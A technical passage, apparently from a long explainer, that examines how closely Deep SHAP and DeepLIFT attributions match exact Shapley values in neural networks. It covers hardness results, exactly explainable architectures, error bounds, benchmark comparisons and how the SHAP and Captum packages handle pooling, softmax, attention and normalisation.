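Average slopes chain correctly along a single line of units. But in networks where several features meet, exact values for the parts don't give exact values for the network, because a unit's total change doesn't determine how to divide that change among its inputs.

Shapley values are implementation invariant because their definition uses only the network's outputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives the usual reason for wanting this property, which is that attributions without it may reflect a model's architecture instead of what the model computes. Sundararajan and colleagues add that training could end at either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and without this property the explanation would depend on which set it reached.

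That second argument is weaker for DeepLIFT than it seems. There are two familiar ways to change a ReLU network's weights without changing its function. One is to reorder the units in a layer, and the other is to multiply a unit's incoming weights and constant by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Neither changes DeepLIFT's attributions, because both the products of weights along each path and the ReLUs' multipliers stay the same. The violation matters more when someone compares different architectures or rewrites a network to make it faster.

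Chen and colleagues concede in their 2022 paper that their version of Deep SHAP doesn't guarantee implementation invariance, but argue that other methods' better guarantees hold only with an exact solution to an intractable problem, and that accepting some bias makes their method much faster. When they explained a model's errors, it was about a hundred times faster than three methods that run the model on altered inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* also describes Deep SHAP as useful despite its bias, because the computation it needs grows only with the size of the network and the number of baselines.

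This is a good argument for using Deep SHAP when every other method takes too much computation. But more computation doesn't reduce the chain rule's error, whereas an unbiased sampling method's errors come from chance and shrink as the number of samples grows. Rewriting the network in an equivalent form also doesn't change the values that sampling converges to.

### How hard are exact values?

As the voting example showed, a backward pass that was exact for every ReLU network would imply P = NP. Marzouk and colleagues' voting-game proof for sigmoid networks needs an extra step because a sigmoid only approximates a sharp yes or no, so a null player's Shapley value may not be exactly zero. The proof therefore uses a small threshold, and a party is a null player exactly when its Shapley value doesn't exceed that threshold.

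A background set doesn't make the problem easier, since a single baseline is a background set of one. Independent features don't help in general either. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that, with independent features, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output. One direction of the proof follows from efficiency. The values add up to $f(x)$ minus the average, so anyone who has them can work out the average. If a network answers yes or no to strings of random bits, its average output is the proportion of strings it accepts. Computing that proportion exactly means counting the accepted strings, which is generally thought to be even harder than finding one.

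These results do not apply to all models. Marzouk and colleagues show that computing exact values takes only polynomial time for linear models, decision trees and sums of decision trees, with either one baseline or a background set. If the trees' outputs are combined by majority vote instead, the problem becomes NP-hard. For a sum of trees, linearity lets us add up each tree's exact values. A majority vote applies a threshold to the sum, so the trees' separate values no longer determine the values for the whole model, a difficulty closely related to Deep SHAP's.

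In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied how a network's shape affects the difficulty of computing exact Shapley values for binarized networks, whose weights and activations can only be −1 or 1. The computation remains hard even if the number of layers is fixed, but it takes polynomial time if the width (the number of units per layer) is bounded.

Counting shows why width matters. Suppose a binarized network has 100 features and only three units in its first layer. There are $2^{100}$ coalitions, but each unit's weighted sum can take at most 101 values, so there are at most about a million combinations of sums. An algorithm can go through the features one at a time, count how many coalitions of each size lead to each combination, and then run the rest of the network once per combination instead of once per coalition. Marzouk and colleagues found that limiting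 how many inputs must agree before a unit switches on makes even very large networks manageable, provided they are narrow.

This doesn't carry over to networks with ordinary weights. The voting network described earlier needed only two ReLUs, but its exact Shapley values are hard to compute in general. The votes can be large numbers, so they can produce exponentially many different sums.

### Networks built for exact values

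Another option is to design the network so that its exact values are easy to compute. In *Shapley Explanation Networks*, Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021) build networks from small modules, usually with two to four inputs each, and compute each module's Shapley values by trying all its coalitions. In one version, Shallow ShapNet, the modules take the features directly as inputs, and the network adds up their outputs. Because Shapley values are linear, adding up the modules' values gives the exact values for the network. With 100 features and one module for every pair, this takes 4,950 modules with four coalitions each, or 19,800 small evaluations.

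A Shallow ShapNet can't represent an interaction among more features than a module has inputs. Wang and colleagues therefore also propose Deep ShapNets, in which each layer's Shapley values become the next layer's inputs. They prove that these networks preserve efficiency and assign zero to unchanged features, but not that the values are exact.

The first example shows that the values can be wrong. The first layer computes the maximum of $(2,1)$ and passes on the values 1.5 and 0.5. The second layer adds its two inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. Its output is 0.5 with only the first input on, 0 with only the second on, and 1 with both, so its Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.25. This is the same wrong answer that Deep SHAP gives. Solving each layer as a larger component doesn't help, because the second layer's Shapley values are calculated by switching 1.5 and 0.5 on and off, whereas switching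 on the original features one at a time would produce 2 and 1.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* reports that Shallow ShapNets predict less accurately than other deep networks, and that the deep version does better but is still more limited than standard networks. Wang and colleagues consider the performance reasonable. They also point out that training can encourage the attributions to be sparse or smooth because they are part of the network, an advantage over explanations added after training.

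Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, get exact values from a deep network without limiting the size of its interactions. They use a decomposition named after the economist John Harsanyi. It assigns each non-empty coalition $S$ the part of its value that no smaller coalition accounts for:

$$I(S) = v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{\emptyset \ne L \subsetneq S} I(L)$$

The Shapley value divides each such part equally among the members of its coalition, as it did with the interaction of −1 in the $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ game.

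In a HarsanyiNet, every hidden unit stands for one coalition. A unit computes a weighted sum of earlier units, but an added step sets it to zero if any of the units that it depends on is zero. It therefore keeps its full activation when all the features that it depends on are on, and drops to zero when any of them is off. A unit that detects a face from an eye, a nose and a mouth would fall silent if any of the three were missing. The network's output is a weighted sum of all these units, so with $R_u$ for the set of features behind unit $u$, $z_u$ for its activation and $w_u$ for its output weight,

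$$\phi_i = \sum_{u \,:\, i \in R_u} \frac{w_u\, z_u}{|R_u|}.$$

One forward pass provides all the activations, and the extra arithmetic takes little time. The method works across many layers because no coalition can leave a unit in a HarsanyiNet partly active. In the first example, the chain rule failed because the maximum could be 1, halfway to its final value, and the ReLU treated the two halves differently.

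Neither design can explain an existing network. A developer has to train a new one, and the exact values describe how that new network computes its predictions. The old network may work differently, even if its predictions are similar.

### Is there a bound on the error?

No useful general bound on Deep SHAP's error appears to be known. Neither *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* nor Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper gives one.

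A bound on the gap between Rescale attributions and Shapley values can't depend only on the function that the network computes. Subtracting the second of Sundararajan and colleagues' two equivalent networks from the first gives a network that outputs zero for every input. Its Shapley values are therefore all zero, but at $(3,1)$ the Rescale rule gives attributions of −0.5 and 0.5. If we multiply this network's output by 1,000 and add it to a network that outputs $x_1$, the result still computes $x_1$. Its Shapley values at $(3,1)$ are 3 and 0, but its Rescale attributions are −497 and 500.

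A bound that uses the weights is possible for networks made of weighted sums and ReLUs. Let $c_p$ be the product of the weights along network path $p$, and $G_p$ the product of the ReLU multipliers along it. The Rescale rule gives feature $i$ the attribution

$$\Delta x_i \sum_{p \in P_i} c_p\, G_p.$$

Its Shapley value has the same form. When only one feature changes, the Rescale rule gives it the entire change in output, so every marginal contribution is also a sum over paths, with multipliers measured for that one step. The Shapley value replaces $G_p$ with its average over all orders, $\bar G_p$. A ReLU's multiplier always lies between 0 and 1, so $G_p$ and $\bar G_p$ do too, and

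$$\lvert \text{error}_i \rvert \le \lvert \Delta x_i \rvert \sum_{p \in P_i} \lvert c_p \rvert.$$

For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(100, 99)$, the bounds are 100 and 99, about twice the actual error of 49.5. They soon become too loose to be useful in deeper networks. Suppose a network has three hidden layers of 100 units, and every weight is randomly 0.1 or −0.1. Each feature is connected to the output by a million paths, and the weights along each path multiply to ±0.0001. If all the ReLUs passed on their inputs unchanged, positive and negative paths would largely cancel, and a feature's multiplier would typically be about 0.1. The bound doesn't account for this cancellation, so it allows an error of 100 for each unit of change in the feature.

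For a single input, Boetius and colleagues' guaranteed bounds on the exact values can check Deep SHAP's attributions wherever those bounds become tight enough.

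## How close does Deep SHAP come to exact Shapley values in tests?

Ancona and colleagues ran the most direct test in 2019, on small networks. DeepLIFT's Rescale and RevealCancel rules were clearly less accurate than a slower approximation, and they call methods like DeepLIFT "fast but coarse". Verified SHAP, the algorithm with guaranteed bounds, can now be used to measure such errors on larger inputs, but the paper that introduced it didn't test Deep SHAP. Other tests check whether attributions are useful or whether they respond to changes in the network, but a method can pass those tests and still be far from the Shapley values.

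### Two measures of error

Ancona and colleagues measured error in two ways. One was the root mean squared error, which compares each estimate $\hat\phi_i$ with the exact Shapley value $\phi_i$:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2}$$

The other measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the features. It is 1 if both lists rank the features identically and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

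Rank correlation can be perfect when the root mean squared error is large, and very poor when the error is small. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(100, 99)$, the Rescale rule gives 100 and −99, and the Shapley values are 50.5 and −49.5. The order is right, so the rank correlation is 1, but the root mean squared error is 49.5. If the exact values were 0.51 and 0.49 and a method gave 0.49 and 0.51, the error would be only 0.02, but the rank correlation would be −1. The right order is enough to find the three most important features, but a lender who tells an applicant how many points a missed payment took off their score needs accurate values.

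### The 2019 comparison

The slower approximation was DASP, Ancona and colleagues' own method. It starts from the fact that in a random order, a feature is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 or any other number of features before it, up to $n - 1$. The Shapley value is therefore an average over coalition sizes:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \; \mathop{E}_{|S| = k} \bigl[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr]$$

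Here $S$ is a random coalition of $k$ other features. For each $k$, DASP treats the weighted sums in the first layer as normally distributed and passes their means and variances through the later layers.

In the earlier example of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$ at $(2, 1, 2)$, switching on $x_3$ changes nothing if no other feature is on. If one other feature is on, it adds either 2 or 1 to the pre-activation, so DASP uses a normal distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Switching on $x_3$ moves this distribution down by 2, and the ReLU's average output falls from about 1.50 to 0.04, a drop of 1.46 compared with the true average drop of 1.5. If both other features are on, the output drops by 2. Averaging over these three cases gives $x_3$ about −1.15. Its Shapley value is −1.17, while RevealCancel gives −1 and Rescale gives −2. DASP's total error over all three features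 is also smaller than RevealCancel's.

Ancona and colleagues compared DASP with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, occlusion and two sampling methods on three tasks:

| Task | Network | Features | Reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | Fully connected | 18 | Exact, for 100 patient records |
| Motifs in DNA | Two convolutional layers, average pooling, one dense layer | 200 | Sampled until they converged, for 50 sequences |
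| Handwritten digits | Two convolutional layers with max pooling, three dense layers | 784 | Sampled until they converged, for 50 images |

An exact explanation for one patient record took 262,144 evaluations of the network. For the digits, six million evaluations took about four hours.

On all three tasks, DASP was closer to the reference values than DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and occlusion. On the Parkinson's data, this was true even when DASP used only a few coalition sizes. The sampling methods could get closer than DASP, but only after many more evaluations. DASP is much slower than DeepLIFT, and each of its many evaluations takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

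The DNA task also helps settle which DeepLIFT rule to use. Ancona and colleagues found that Shrikumar and colleagues' combination of Rescale on the convolutional layers and RevealCancel on the dense layer was the most accurate backpropagation-based method. This supports the suspicion that some of the noise from RevealCancel on convolutional layers was approximation error, but it isn't conclusive because the two studies used different baselines and somewhat different networks.

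Ancona and colleagues left Deep SHAP out of the comparison because they consider it equivalent to the Rescale rule with a fixed baseline of zero. This is right for the Parkinson's and DNA networks, which contain only weighted sums and activation functions with one input. But the digit network has max-pooling layers, which DeepLIFT and the original Deep SHAP treat differently, so the digit results don't necessarily apply to Deep SHAP.

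The test also used a single baseline, while Deep SHAP now averages over a background set. Errors from different baselines can partly cancel, so the average could be more accurate than the 2019 results suggest. We would need a test with a background set to know.

### Bias and variance

Sampling methods and Deep SHAP make different kinds of error. The expected squared error of any estimate has two parts:

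$$E\bigl[(\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\bigl(E[\hat\phi_i] - \phi_i\bigr)^2}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)}_{\text{variance}}$$

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* classifies Deep SHAP as biased but free of variance, meaning that its runs all give the same result but averaging them doesn't remove the error. It classifies methods that average over random orders as unbiased, though their results differ between runs.

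In $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(3,1)$, $x_1$ adds 3 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second. A sampling method that tries a single random order will therefore report 3 or 2, and either is 0.5 away from the Shapley value of 2.5. The Rescale rule reports 3, so it is also off by 0.5. With more random orders, the typical error of sampling shrinks with the square root of their number:

| Random orders | Typical error of sampling | Error of Rescale |
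|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

If a feature's marginal contribution has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across feature orders, and Deep SHAP's bias for that feature is $b$, sampling becomes more accurate than Deep SHAP after about $\sigma^2/b^2$ orders. For a digit image with 784 pixels, each order takes 785 evaluations. If $\sigma$ is three times $b$, sampling needs nine orders, or about 7,000 evaluations, to match the accuracy Deep SHAP reaches with two forward passes and one backward pass. If $b$ is very small, sampling may take far too long to match it. Deep SHAP can therefore be the better choice, but only if its bias is small, and its output doesn't show whether it is.

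Deep SHAP gives the same values on every run only if the background set is fixed. Yuan and colleagues found that the values vary between random draws of the background set. Drawing a larger set reduces this variation, but the average bias remains.

Antithetic sampling is one way to make sampling more efficient. It follows each random order with the same order reversed. With two features, one such pair covers both possible orders and gives the exact Shapley values. One pair also gives exact values for any number of features $n$ if they interact only in pairs, and it takes about $2n$ evaluations. Whichever of two features comes second gets the credit for their interaction, so averaging over an order and its reverse gives each feature half. Interactions among three or more features still cause sampling error.

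*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* benchmarks sampling methods on tree models, for which exact values are easy to compute. The benchmark doesn't cover Deep SHAP, which doesn't apply to models made only of trees. An antithetic version of Kernel SHAP converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, the fastest methods were those that can take more samples for features whose contributions vary most.

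The same review concludes that DeepLIFT has a higher bias than DASP and ShapNets. The comparison with DASP is more useful because DeepLIFT and DASP can both explain an existing network.

One can estimate Deep SHAP's bias by running an unbiased sampling method on a few inputs with the same background set. The spread of the sampled contributions gives an estimate of the sampling error. If Deep SHAP's attribution differs from the sampled value by much more than this error, the difference is probably bias. Rerunning Deep SHAP with the same background set would not reveal the bias, because it would produce the same numbers.

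### Guaranteed bounds

Sampling gives a probable range for a Shapley value, while Verified SHAP gives a range that is certain to contain it. Boetius and colleagues start with all coalitions in one group and repeatedly split groups in two, according to whether a particular feature is on or off. If a group fixes $s$ features, of which $r$ are on, its share of the Shapley formula's total weight is

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

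For each group, the algorithm passes ranges of values through the network, instead of single values, to find limits on how much the feature being explained can change the output. It then multiplies each group's limits by the group's weight and adds up the results to get a lower and an upper bound on the Shapley value.

We return to $x_1$ in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(3,1)$. We start with one group of weight 1, in which $x_2$ may be on or off. If $x_1$ is on, the pre-activation and the output are both between 2 and 3. If $x_1$ is off, the pre-activation is between −1 and 0, so the output is 0. The Shapley value of $x_1$ must therefore lie between 2 and 3, which still allows the Rescale rule's attribution of 3. Splitting the group by whether $x_2$ is on gives two groups of weight $\tfrac12$. Here $x_1$ adds 3 when $x_2$ is off and 2 when $x_2$ is on, so both bounds on its Shapley value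 become 2.5, which rules out the Rescale attribution.

Large networks don't necessarily need many splits. Boetius and colleagues trained networks of increasing size to tell edible from poisonous mushrooms, and the time to find exact values grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. The number of splits depends on how complicated the learned function is, so a linear model needs none, however many features it has. Most of the mushroom networks were equally accurate, so they had probably learned similar functions.

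Boetius and colleagues used the exact values to test four estimators. LeverageSHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP, an older relative, and LinearMSR performed about as well as LeverageSHAP. TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets. They mention Deep SHAP but don't test it. All four tested estimators run the network on sampled coalitions, so the results don't measure errors from a chain rule.

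Adding Deep SHAP to this test would be easy. The networks are ordinary, mostly with ReLUs, and the estimators were compared using the average input as a single baseline, as in Lundberg and Lee's original definition of Deep SHAP. One network, which predicts whether credit card customers will default, has 23 features and three hidden layers of 64 units, so errors could build up over several layers. In a separate speed test with a background set of 100 inputs, Verified SHAP typically took 133 seconds to find the exact values for one customer. Deep SHAP would need only a few extra passes through the network for each baseline.

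Bounds on Shapley values can be useful even if they never meet. For a network that classifies sonar signals using 60 features, the algorithm took 13 seconds to find every Shapley value to within 10% of the network's output. An attribution outside these bounds is wrong by at least its distance from the nearer bound, though one inside them may also be wrong.

Boetius and colleagues blur this distinction for a dataset on faults in steel plates, where they couldn't compute exact values. They measured each estimate's distance from the nearer bound, even if the estimate lay between the bounds, and called the result an "optimistic" error. But the true error can be smaller. In the example above, 2.5 is exactly right, but this measure would give it an error of 0.5 because the first bounds are 2 and 3. An optimistic measure would count any estimate between the bounds as having no error.

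The method failed to find tight bounds for three datasets with 28, 56 and 58 features but succeeded on the sonar data with 60, so the number of features alone doesn't determine whether it works. However, the first, loose bounds are a good guide to how much work remains, so users can find out early whether a network is a suitable test case.

### Removing the highest-ranked features

Many studies evaluate attributions by ablation. They remove the features that a method ranks highest, usually by setting them to a baseline value, and record how much the output changes. Ablation is popular because it doesn't require exact Shapley values.

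In 2017, Lundberg and Lee repeated Shrikumar and colleagues' pixel-erasing test on 20 random images of handwritten digits, turning 8s into 3s. The newer version of DeepLIFT shifted the network's log-odds more than the original did, and Lundberg and Lee took the results as support for using better estimates of Shapley values.

This is weak evidence about accuracy, and not only because there were so few images. The score in an ablation test depends on which features a method ranks highest, and exact Shapley values don't always give the best ranking for that purpose. Let

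$$f = 3\max(x_1, x_2) + x_3,$$

with every feature rising from 0 to 1. The output rises to 4. Either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is enough to produce the first 3, so their Shapley values are 1.5 each, and that of $x_3$ is 1. Now compare these with a method that wrongly gives the features 1, 1 and 2:

| Features removed | Drop in output, exact Shapley values | Drop in output, wrong attributions |
|---|---|---|
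| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

If we remove one feature, the wrong attributions do better in the test. Going by the exact values, we would remove $x_1$ or $x_2$, but the other one keeps the output at 4. If we remove two features, the exact values do better. So the result can depend on how many features the researchers remove.

Ablation can also miss large errors. The Rescale attributions of 100 and −99 rank the features in the same order as the Shapley values of 50.5 and −49.5, so both would get the same score. The test on digits has the same weakness, because doubling every attribution would leave the choice of pixels unchanged.

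These objections also apply to the ablation tests that Chen and colleagues used, including the one on men aged 62 to 75. Such tests can show that Deep SHAP finds features whose removal matters. That and its speed may be all a developer needs for debugging. But the tests can't show that a feature with an attribution of 0.3 has a Shapley value near 0.3.

### Do the attributions depend on the whole network?

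Attributions should at least depend on every part of the network that affects the output. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer. This changes the output, so the attributions should change too. They used a small image classifier and two large ones, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 images.

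Many methods failed because they produced almost the same picture after the last layer, and even some of the convolutional layers, were randomized. They also gave nearly identical explanations for the correct class and for a randomly chosen one. Of the methods that replace backpropagation's usual rules with their own, only DeepLIFT passed.

The failures have a mathematical explanation. Several of the methods pass back only positive credit, so each layer multiplies the credit by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices sends any starting credit in the same direction. For example, suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its credit to the unit directly below it and one third to the other. After one layer, credit from the first unit is split 0.67 to 0.33, and credit from the second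 0.33 to 0.67. After five layers, the splits are 0.502 to 0.498 and 0.498 to 0.502, so the result barely depends on which output unit the credit came from.

Sixt and colleagues attribute DeepLIFT's success to its rule for linear layers, which mixes the positive and negative contributions that DeepLIFT otherwise keeps apart. A negative weight can turn a negative contribution into a positive one, and vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing and passed the two kinds of contribution back separately, DeepLIFT failed like the other methods.

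Deep SHAP usually relies on the Rescale rule, which gives positive and negative contributions the same multiplier and so doesn't need to keep them apart. Credit passes back through the ordinary signed weights, and the mixing remains, so Deep SHAP should pass the test too. Gradient × input, which matches the Rescale rule in some ReLU networks, also passes credit through signed weights and didn't show the problem, which further supports this prediction.

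This is only an inference, because Sixt and colleagues' theorem explains why methods without negative credit fail but doesn't prove that methods with it succeed. Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, another backward method, pass back negative credit and failed anyway because the positive credit dominated.

A method can also pass the test and still assign credit badly. Gradient × input responds to changes in the later layers, but it can give no credit to the features that produced the entire output, as it did in the saturated network.

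## What do the software packages compute, and on which networks does it work?

The SHAP package implements Deep SHAP as DeepExplainer, and Captum, Meta's package for explaining PyTorch models, implements it as DeepLiftShap. Both apply the Rescale rule once for each baseline and average the results. They suit networks built from weighted sums and activation functions that each take one input. Captum's current code also has rules for most, but not all, of the steps inside a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

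### From an input to its attributions

To explain one output for an input $x$ with $k$ baselines, both packages follow the same steps:

1. Copy the input $k$ times and pair each copy with one baseline.
2. Run the network on all $2k$ rows as one batch, and keep the values that enter and leave each non-linear operation.
3. Run a backward pass from the chosen output. Linear operations use their ordinary gradient. At an activation function, replace the derivative with the change in output divided by the change in input. If the input has hardly changed, keep the derivative.
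4. For each baseline $b$, multiply each feature's multiplier by $x_i - b_i$.
5. Average these attributions over the $k$ baselines.

DeepExplainer pairs each baseline with a copy of the input and runs both rows forward and backward through the network. With 100 baselines, that is 200 rows in each direction. Almost half of the forward work is redundant, because the 100 copies of the input all produce the same values. DeepExplainer also repeats the procedure for every output, so explaining all ten classes of a digit network takes about ten times as long as explaining one. A setting can restrict it to the highest-scoring outputs.

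SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 baselines and describes the results as approximate. It also states that the variance of the estimated averages falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ baselines, but that is the rate for the standard error, and the variance falls as $1/N$.

### Which rule for which operation?

Neither package uses RevealCancel. Captum's documentation says it will be added in later releases. A note in SHAP's *deep_tf.py*, an older copy of the package's TensorFlow code, says the code doesn't use it, and SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) don't mention it for any version from December 2023 to May 2026, so it is wrong to describe DeepExplainer as using both of DeepLIFT's rules.

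There is a similar formula in both packages, but for a different purpose. Some operations combine two values that both change, such as a product. For an operation $g(a, b)$ with baseline values $a'$ and $b'$, the packages give $a$ its two-player Shapley value:

$$C_a = \tfrac12\bigl[g(a, b') - g(a', b')\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[g(a, b) - g(a', b)\bigr]$$

RevealCancel's two players are groups of inputs to a weighted sum, while here they are the two factors themselves. For a product, the formula simplifies to

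$$C_a = \Delta a \cdot \frac{b + b'}{2}.$$

Suppose a network multiplies a value by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the value passes through. The gate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value from 1 to 5, so the product rises by 3.8, from 0.2 to 4. The rule gives the gate $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ and the value $4 \times 0.5 = 2$, which add up to 3.8. Ordinary gradients would give them 3 and 3.2, which add up to 6.2 because the gradients count the interaction, $0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$, twice.

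Captum and the older TensorFlow code do not apply "Shapley equations" to max pooling. They use them only for a maximum of two separate arrays of numbers, although SHAP's project description lists the maximum among the components that it linearises this way. In a pooling layer, they assign the entire change in the maximum to a single input. If the maximum rises, that is the input that is largest now, and if it falls, the input that was largest at the baseline.

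Under this rule, the three men in Lundberg and Lee's quiz would get \$5, \$0 and \$0 instead of \$3, \$2 and \$0. If a network takes the maximum of only two values, a programmer can avoid this by writing the maximum as an operation on two arrays. But pooling layers are common, and SHAP's *PyTorch Deep Explainer MNIST example* uses a network with two of them.

The pooling rule is still better than the ordinary gradient. If the inputs to a pooling unit go from 0 and 9 to 10 and 6, the maximum rises by 1, from 9 to 10. Using the gradient would attribute 10 to the first input, which is that input's whole rise. The packages attribute 1 to it, which preserves efficiency.

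| Operation | What the packages use | Exact for the operation alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Ordinary gradient | Yes |
| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | Output change over input change | Yes |
| Product or maximum of two arrays | Average over the two orders | Yes |
| Max pooling | Entire change to one input | No |
| Softmax | Separate rules for its steps, or one slope per score | No |

### Operations without a rule

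If an operation has no rule, Captum uses the operation's ordinary gradient without warning. The older TensorFlow code does the same for models that run as a fixed graph, but stops with an error in TensorFlow's newer eager mode. DeepExplainer's PyTorch version prints a warning. In a forum post, *Problem with Shap Deep Explainer in fastai model*, a user reported warnings about two unrecognised layers, Flatten and AdaptiveMaxPool2d. The Flatten warning was harmless because flattening only rearranges numbers, so the ordinary gradient is correct. AdaptiveMaxPool2d is a form of max pooling, for which the ordinary gradient can give the wrong total. SHAP added support for Flatten in October 2025.

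DeepExplainer has an additivity check, on by default, that can detect a missing rule. It compares the sum of the attributions with the difference between the output and the average output over the background set. In the older TensorFlow code, the program stops with an error unless

$$\Bigl|\, f(x) - \frac1k \sum_{b} f(b) - \sum_i \phi_i \,\Bigr| < 0.01.$$

This limit doesn't depend on the scale of the output. For a model that predicts house prices in dollars, rounding error alone could exceed it. For a model whose outputs never exceed 0.005, attributions of zero for every feature would always pass. The check also uses the average over all baselines, so a positive error for one baseline can cancel a negative error for another.

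Captum reports the discrepancy for each pair of input and baseline, which prevents such cancellation. But it does so only on request and sets no limit on the discrepancy, so users must decide how large is too large.

Using the same activation layer twice in a network can also make Captum stop with an error. Captum stores only one set of values per layer, so the second use overwrites the first. During the backward pass, it deletes the stored values after using them once, which leaves none for the other use. If it kept them, it would apply the wrong slope to one of the uses, and the total would usually be wrong. Writing the activation as a function call avoids the problem, because each call keeps its own values.

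### A missing rule in a DNA model

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* shows what a missing rule can do in practice. Tangermeme is a software package for models that read DNA, with its own version of Deep SHAP. The tutorial uses BPNet, a convolutional network that reads 2,114 letters of DNA. This copy predicts where the protein GATA2 binds. One part of its output is the total amount of binding, and another is a profile of binding across 1,000 positions.

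The test sequence was random except for a strong GATA2 motif in the middle, and the baselines were 20 shuffled versions of it. For the total, tangermeme and Captum gave the same attributions, with discrepancies of less than a millionth. Explaining the profile requires reducing it to a single number, which the tutorial does by multiplying each position's score by its softmax probability and summing the products. Neither package had a rule for this custom step, and the discrepancies rose to between 0.66 and 1.40. Only tangermeme printed a warning.

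The attributions still looked plausible because the motif stood out with or without a rule for the custom step. The faulty attributions also highlighted a weaker motif, which disappeared once the custom step had a rule. The predicted profile showed no clear peak at that motif, but a biologist who judged the faulty attributions by eye could have concluded that the network had found a binding site there.

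That test used an older version of Captum. The current code has a rule for products, which should prevent this particular failure.

The check can also raise a false alarm. Researchers who work with DNA often adjust the multipliers to account for each position holding exactly one letter. The adjusted scores no longer have to add up to the change in output, but Captum calculates its discrepancies after the adjustment. For the binding total, it reported discrepancies between −2.3 and −3.8, although nothing was wrong with the underlying attributions. Rounding causes much smaller discrepancies, which stayed below 0.0001 on a graphics processor and almost disappeared with higher numerical precision. tangermeme's advice is to suspect a missing rule if discrepancies regularly exceed 0.01.

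### A wrong answer that passes the check

Tangermeme's remedy treated the custom step as a set of activation functions with one input each. This brought the discrepancies back below a millionth, but it doesn't show that the new attributions were right. The rule for such functions assigns each output's change entirely to the corresponding input, so the total is correct whatever the step computes, unless an input stays the same while its output changes. In this step, every probability depends on all the scores, which the rule ignores.

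The packages' own softmax rules have a similar weakness. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose that the scores for two classes rise from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 5)$. The probability of the first class falls from 0.5 to about 0.02:

| | First score | Second score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum and the older SHAP code | −0.48 | 0 | −0.48 |
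| Shapley values | 0.12 | −0.60 | −0.48 |

The rise in the first score can only have made the first class more probable, yet it is assigned the entire fall in that class's probability. The attributions still add up to the correct total, so the additivity check passes.

The error arises because the code subtracts the largest score from every score before taking exponentials, to avoid very large numbers. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the shifted scores go from $(0, 0)$ to $(-4, 0)$, as if the first had fallen by 4 and the second had stayed the same. The code then passes each shifted score's credit to the original score of the same class, although the second score caused the shift. According to a comment in SHAP's code, the program avoids this subtraction because it might "mess up the attributions", but the lines below the comment perform it. Captum's separate rule for softmax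 layers doesn't use the shift, but it gives the same result here because it credits each probability's change to the score of the same class.

If the first score stays at 0 and the second rises to 2, the first probability falls by 0.38, but both scores receive an attribution of zero. In that case the check does detect the error. Users can avoid both problems at the end of a classifier by explaining the score before the softmax, much as Shrikumar and colleagues recommend for the sigmoid.

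### Attention, normalisation and gates

Transformers also use softmax inside the network, where users can't leave it out. In an attention layer, each word's vector produces a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies each query by all the keys to get scores, applies softmax to turn the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the values. A rule for one-input functions can't handle these steps, because both multiplications combine two arrays that change with the input, and each softmax weight depends on many scores.

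For a product of two changing matrices, Captum uses the average of one matrix's baseline and actual values as the multiplier for the other, as in the gate example. This is exact for the multiplication itself, because each entry of the result is a sum of products of two numbers. The matrix rule in the older SHAP code is less suitable for attention because it divides the change in the result by the change in a factor, entry by entry, and the matrices in attention usually don't have compatible shapes for this.

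Captum applies its rules only if the model's code performs these steps separately. PyTorch also offers a single function that computes all of attention, and Captum uses the ordinary gradient for that function because it has no rule for it. Two implementations of the same transformer can therefore produce the same predictions but different attributions.

Layer normalisation has the same problem. It subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so every output depends on every input. If there are only two numbers, the larger becomes 1 and the smaller −1, ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the first number rises from 0 to 3 while the second stays at 1, the first output rises from −1 to 1, and only the first number can have caused this. But the output's gradient with respect to the first number is zero at 3, because a slight further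 increase wouldn't change the output. Captum has no rule for layer normalisation, so it uses this gradient and gives the first number no credit. Batch normalisation doesn't cause this problem, because a trained network uses fixed means and standard deviations, which makes the operation linear.

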